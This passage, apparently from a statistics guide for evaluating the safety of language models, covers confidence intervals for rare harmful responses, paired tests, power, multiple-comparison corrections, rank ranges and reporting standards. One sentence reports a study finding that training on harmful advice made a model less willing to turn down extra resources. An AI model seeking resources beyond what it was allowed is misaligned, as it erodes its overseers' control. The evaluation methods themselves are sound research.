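The intervals so far use the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation fails on small benchmarks. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

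That figure is an average over models of every accuracy from 0% to 100%. Uncertainty is harder to estimate when harms are rare. If a model's true harmful-response rate is 1%, a test with 100 prompts finds no failures 37% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 0% and misses the true rate. The table compares 95% intervals for two results on 300 independent prompts.

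| Method | No failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.1% to 2.1% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.3% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 1.2% | 0.4% to 2.9% |

The bootstrap resamples the observed scores thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. If every score is 0, every resample averages 0 and the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a normal test would not reject when the standard error is computed from that rate instead of the observed one. The exact interval uses binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is often wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval initially treats all rates as equally likely. After k failures in n prompts, the distribution of the rate is Beta(1 +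 k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Their main simulations favour Bayesian methods by drawing the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that those methods assume. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as the normal approximation's.

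The upper bound of about 1% given earlier for no failures in 300 prompts is a one-sided limit. A model with failure rate r passes all 300 with probability (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when r = 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit. If the judge catches only half of all harmful responses, the limit on the true rate is about 2%. If the 300 prompts are 60 requests in five wordings each, and the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are only 60 independent trials and the limit is 4.9%. A test without failures can't show how strongly results correlate across wordings, so the evaluator needs other evidence for that.

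Comparing two models with few failures calls for an exact paired test. The test uses only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally safe, each such prompt is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose model C passes all 300 prompts and model D fails four. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval for the difference in failure rates that just excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is weak evidence of a difference. D would have to fail at least six prompts for p to fall below 0.05.

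In the main example, the models differ on 35 prompts, and the normal approximation (p = 0.011) nearly agrees with the exact test (p = 0.017). A Bayesian version of the exact test with a uniform prior gives a 99.4% probability that A is safer. Miller considers the central limit theorem sufficient for any benchmark with many questions, but Bowyer and colleagues object that nobody can say in advance how many is enough. For differences in safety, the number of prompts on which the models differ is a better guide than the total, since two models might differ on only four of 5,000 prompts. All of these p-values and probabilities assume independent prompts, so they are invalid if the 500 prompts represent only 100 distinct requests.

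### How many prompts to use

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, Miller's formula gives the number of independent prompts as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and Var(d) is the paired variance. With several responses per prompt, ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K replaces Var(d). The evaluator has to estimate the variance from earlier results. For harmful-response rates it is q − δ², where q is the share of prompts on which the two models differ. The table uses q = 7%, as in the example.

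| Difference to detect | Independent prompts | Prompts in groups of five, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 600 | 1,800 (360 requests) |
| 2 points | 1,370 | 4,100 (820 requests) |
| 1 point | 5,500 | 16,500 (3,300 requests) |

If the true difference is 3 points, 500 independent prompts would detect it 72% of the time, while 100 requests, each written in five wordings, would detect it 31% of the time. With a fixed number of prompts, writing new requests improves detection far more than rewording old ones. An evaluator who compares many pairs of models also needs a stricter significance level and therefore more prompts.

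Many safety tests are much smaller than this. Kaplan's harmful-request test uses 35 requests from HarmBench, and he calculates that it could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. One of his models refused 87% of these requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. That 8-point drop would worry a developer if it were real, but the test was too small to distinguish it from chance.

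Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect, because only large estimates reach significance. In a preliminary run with few questions, Kaplan found that training on harmful advice made a model about 18 points less likely to turn down extra resources. When he wrote new questions on that trait, the drop was 12 points. He had chosen the trait because its first result was large, so the second was likely to be smaller.

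A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two models are equally safe. Kaplan therefore reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the difference. For models A and B, tested on 100 requests in five wordings, the range is ±6.3 points. The test doesn't establish that A is safer, but B's harmful-response rate could still be 6 points higher.

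## Testing and reporting a ranking of many models

Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally safe and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 pairs would appear to differ by chance. Testing every pair on five metrics would take 180 comparisons and produce an average of nine false differences.

Reporting a 95% interval for each score is not enough to establish a ranking. Each interval contains its model's true score 95% of the time, but nine independent intervals all do so only 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time. A ranking also depends on the differences between models' scores, which need their own paired intervals.

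### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Most corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of declaring at least one false difference in the whole set. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, for each of the 36 pairs. Li used this correction for his 19 variants of DPO.

Holm's procedure has the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values of all m comparisons and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, reporting a difference for each until one is above its cutoff. To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the comparisons are between equally good models. At most m − m₀ other comparisons can come before the first of these, so its cutoff is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values is that small is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%.

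The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false differences among those declared. The evaluator compares each k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/m, finds the largest p-value below its cutoff, and declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values. The table shows the results of the three procedures on invented p-values for four models.

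| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Differences declared | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without a correction, the evaluator would declare five differences significant. Controlling the false discovery rate is suitable when the evaluator is looking for pairs of models to test again. A published ranking needs control of the family-wise error rate, because one false difference can put the wrong model first.

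In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, and a Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. Six independent tests would have given 26.5% without correction, but these tests are not independent because each model appears in three of the pairs.

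Bonferroni and Holm don't account for this overlap, which makes them stricter than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends two alternatives for small tests. Shaffer's procedure rules out impossible combinations, such as C equaling both A and B when A and B differ. The Romano–Wolf procedure estimates from the data how strongly the comparisons are correlated, and Arawjo recommends it only when there are at least 30 items. For nine models the gain may be small. If every pair has the same standard error, Bonferroni requires a gap of 3.20 standard errors, while Tukey's test, which accounts for the overlap, requires 3.10. A single comparison planned in advance requires 1.96.

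These corrections account only for chance, so they can't remove a judge's bias towards one model. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false differences were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge makes little random error. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, people label a random sample of responses, and the evaluator adds the average difference in that sample (human score minus judge score) to the judge's average over all responses.

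### Nine models on MMLU

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested the ranking of nine instruction-tuned models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, using accuracies from the Llama 3 technical report. The table shows the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking. The third column is calculated from the published accuracies as if each model had answered different questions. The last column has p-values, Holm-adjusted for all 36 pairs, and those below 0.05 are significant.

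| Pair, higher score first | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 405B, GPT-4 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-4, Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 70B, Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.065 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | 11.9 | 0.0036 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 11.8 | 0.0036 |
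| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.065 |

Three of the eight gaps fail after Holm's correction, including the one between first and second place. All three would have passed without it, with p-values between 0.017 and 0.029 by the normal approximation. The other 33 pairs pass easily, so Holm's procedure then requires the smallest of the three remaining p-values to be below 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It is slightly above that, so the procedure stops and all three gaps fail.

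Chandrahas calls three an upper bound because the models' answers to individual questions aren't public, so he had to use an unpaired test. The true number may well be zero, since all three gaps would be significant in a paired test if two models' results correlated at only about 0.1 across questions. In the data that Mandujano Reyes analysed, described next, the standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.4.

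The bound assumes independent questions, but MMLU's questions come from 57 subjects. Chandrahas also notes that the accuracies may not all come from the same evaluation procedure. A difference in procedure could easily produce a one-point gap, and no test on these figures could detect that difference.

### One statistical model for all the scores

Mandujano Reyes compared six open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, sampled from all 14 subjects. He proposes analysing such scores with a mixed model, which combines fixed effects for the things being compared with random effects for things sampled from a larger population. The score of language model m on question i in subject c is

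s_icm = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_ic + ε_icm.

Here μ is the overall average and α_m is the fixed effect of the language model. The random effects u_c and δ_ic describe how easy the subject and the question are for all the models, and ε_icm is the remaining variation.

With only two models, A and B, subtracting their scores on the same question gives

s_icA − s_icB = (α_A − α_B) + (ε_icA − ε_icB).

The subject and question effects cancel, so the estimate of α_A − α_B is the average difference, with the paired standard error described earlier. Testing whether the models differ then gives the same result as a paired t-test.

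The subject effect u_c also cancels, so this model does not account for differences that correlate within a subject. Mandujano Reyes writes that it reproduces Miller's clustered formula for a difference, but the equation above has no term that could produce the clustering. In the earlier example of 100 requests in five wordings, it would give a margin of 2.3 points instead of the correct 4.0. The remedy is to add a random effect v_cm for how much better or worse model m does on cluster c than the other terms predict. The difference then contains v_cA − v_cB, which every question in the cluster shares.

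Leaving out the question effect instead makes the standard error too large. When Mandujano Reyes included only the subject effect, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired test's 1.28.

Of the 15 model pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after Bonferroni or Holm correction. Two of those three remained significant in the full mixed model. The third, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033, so whether that pair differs significantly depends on which of two reasonable methods is used.

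Mandujano Reyes advises starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all. The test found clear evidence that they do (p = 0.0005), but it doesn't identify which models differ. Holm's procedure is valid without this test.

### Intervals for ranks and groups of tied models

The corrected comparisons also give a range of possible ranks for each model, using the method described in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). With K models, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models shown to be better than it, and its worst is K minus the number shown to be worse. The table applies this method to the six models. The three significant pairs are inferred from the accuracies and the paired standard error of 1.28 points. With that standard error, a gap must be at least about 3.8 points to be significant after Bonferroni correction.

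| Model | Accuracy (%) | Shown better | Shown worse | Possible ranks | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 4 | a |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 5 | a, b |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 6 | a, b, c |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 6 | a, b, c |
| Yi-6B | 25.3 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 6 | b, c |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8 | 2 | 0 | 3 to 6 | c |

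Models that share a letter do not differ significantly. The groups overlap because the second model does not differ significantly from either the first or the fifth, although the first is significantly better than the fifth. Dividing the list into separate tiers would hide this. The data support the claim that Mistral-7B-v0.1 is in the top four, but not the claim that it is the best.

If all 15 intervals for the differences contain the true values, all six rank ranges are also correct, so the whole table has at least 95% coverage. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compares these simultaneous ranges with narrower ones that have 95% coverage for one model at a time. A developer who decided before the test to look only at Mistral-7B-v0.1 would need to correct for just five comparisons, which would narrow that model's range to ranks 1–3. A developer who picks a model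 because it came first needs the simultaneous range.

### Why the winner's score is too good

A model can come first because it is better or because measurement error favoured it, so the winner's measured score tends to be better than its true score. Suppose nine models all have a true harmful-response rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests each on 500 prompts. The standard error is 1.34 points. The lowest of nine independent normal values is on average 1.49 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner's expected measured rate is 10 − 1.49 × 1.34 = 8.0%.

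The bias grows with the number of models, to 1.87 standard errors for 20 models and 2.51 for 100. It is smaller if one model is clearly better than the rest. Testing every model on the same prompts also reduces the bias, because an easy set of prompts lowers every model's rate and doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.6 between the models' errors, the expected winning rate in the example is 8.7%.

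An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the winner by its score. With nine equal models and independent errors, the winner's 95% interval misses its true rate about 20% of the time. The simplest solution is to test the winner again on new prompts and report that score. The evaluator can also split the prompts beforehand, choosing the winner on one half and estimating its rate on the other. Training a method with ten seeds and reporting the best run introduces the same bias.

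### Showing that two models are equivalent

A difference between two models may be nonsignificant only because the test is small. To show that the models are equivalent, an evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because this method amounts to two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

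The following examples use a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −3.4 to 4.4 | −2.8 to 3.8 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Equivalent |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Different, but equivalent in practice |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Different by more than the margin |

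A significance test alone would not distinguish between the first two rows. The result in the third row is common on very large benchmarks, where even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

If two models are truly equal but give different results on 7% of prompts, an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 2 points requires (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.07/0.02², or about 1,500 independent prompts. A developer who wants to switch to a cheaper model may only need to show that it isn't worse by more than 2 points. This test uses only one end of the interval and requires about 1,100 prompts.

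*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* also uses a margin of 2 points, but for a different purpose. It separates two models only if the evidence shows that they differ by more than the margin. Adding the margin gave overlapping ranges of ranks to models that were clearly separated without it. The overlap doesn't prove that the models are equivalent, since they could still differ by more than 2 points.

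### Questions, seeds and base models as samples

Claims about an alignment method usually extend to new questions, new training runs and new base models. A hierarchical model treats each of these as a sample from a larger population. For method i applied to base model j, in training run r and on question k, one version is

log( p/(1 − p) ) = μ + m_i + b_j + (mb)_ij + t_ijr + q_k,

where p is the probability of a harmful response. The effect m_i of each method is fixed. The terms for base models, for interactions, for training runs (t) and for questions (q) each come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and its own variance, which the analysis estimates from the data.

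Once the variances are estimated, an analyst can pull unreliable results towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the earlier example, a method gained 6, 4, 5 and −3 points on four base models. The average was 3, each gain had a standard error of 2 from the choice of prompts, and the remaining variance was 12.7. Partial pooling keeps 12.7/(12.7 + 2²) = 0.76 of each gain's deviation from the average, so the gain of 6 becomes 5.3 and the loss of 3 becomes a loss of 1.6. Pooling the scores of competing models in the same way also reduces the winner's bias, because the most extreme scores move the most.

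*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for such analyses, built by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It uses Bayesian models that group questions into subdomains and subdomains into domains. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is 78%, but the hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domain scores. Much of the difference comes from weighting the domains equally, which a simple average of the two scores would also do.

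The package's developers recommend it especially for small datasets, but that is where results depend most on the prior, the assumption about plausible values before seeing the data. In this example, the prior implies that domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2 to 3 percentage points near 50%. The real difference was 37 points. Thousands of questions outweighed the prior, but with 20 questions per domain, it would pull the two estimates close together. Three or four base models also provide little information about how much a method's effect varies, so the prior would strongly influence the estimate of that variance.

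When the team compared Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, the hierarchical analysis and ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. Neither analysis paired the two models' answers by question, although both models had answered the same questions.

Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. Small samples make this more likely because they widen the interval. Suppose one model answers 10 of 20 questions correctly (a 95% interval of 30% to 70%) and another answers 600 of 1,000 (57% to 63%). The models would count as equivalent under this rule, but the data are consistent with the second model being anywhere from 10 points worse to 30 points better. Setting a margin for the difference between the models' scores avoids this mistake.

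They argue that estimating everything in one statistical model also makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Partial pooling shrinks many chance differences, but it doesn't guarantee a 5% family-wise error rate, and how well it works depends on the prior.

NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study by Keller and colleagues in February 2026, describes similar mixed models for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two reasoning tasks had average scores of about 83%, but the language models answered repeated questions less consistently on one of them. An evaluator could use this result to decide where repeated sampling is worthwhile.

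### What a report should contain

Few benchmark papers include any of this analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It recommends that every benchmark report its sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for its main scores. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and practice may have improved since 2024. NIST has also been drafting voluntary guidance, and invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

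For a ranking of aligned models or alignment methods, a report should contain:

- the claim, including whether it concerns released models or a training method, and which other base models and requests it should apply to
- the exact base models, whether each was already instruction-tuned, their scores before alignment training, and the number of training runs
- the scorer, including the judge's version and full prompt, the thresholds, the treatment of refusals and unreadable outputs, and the results of checks against human labels
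- the result on every metric in its original units, with the number of prompts and of distinct requests
- the rule for combining metrics, with its weights and any pass thresholds, and evidence that the evaluator fixed it before seeing the results
- intervals for the differences between models, with a statement of which sources of error they include
- the possible ranks and the groups of inseparable models, with the number of comparisons and the correction used
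- sensitivity checks, such as other defensible weights, a second judge and leaving out one benchmark or base model at a time
- item-level data, with one row for each response that identifies the model, training run, prompt, group of related prompts and score from each judge

Fixing the aggregation rule beforehand matters because a correction for multiple comparisons accounts only for the comparisons included in it. An evaluator who tries ten weightings and publishes the one in which a favoured model wins has made many more comparisons than the report shows. A dated public plan is good evidence that this didn't happen. Analyses the evaluator thought of later can still be useful if the report labels them as exploratory.

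Item-level data let readers repeat almost every analysis with their own choices. With these data, Chandrahas could have used a paired test to determine whether the three MMLU gaps were significant. Safety researchers may have good reasons to withhold the text of harmful responses, and benchmark authors may want to keep their prompts out of future training data. They can still publish the scores with a code number for each prompt and each group of related prompts, which is enough to compute paired and clustered standard errors, test other weights and form corrected rank groups.
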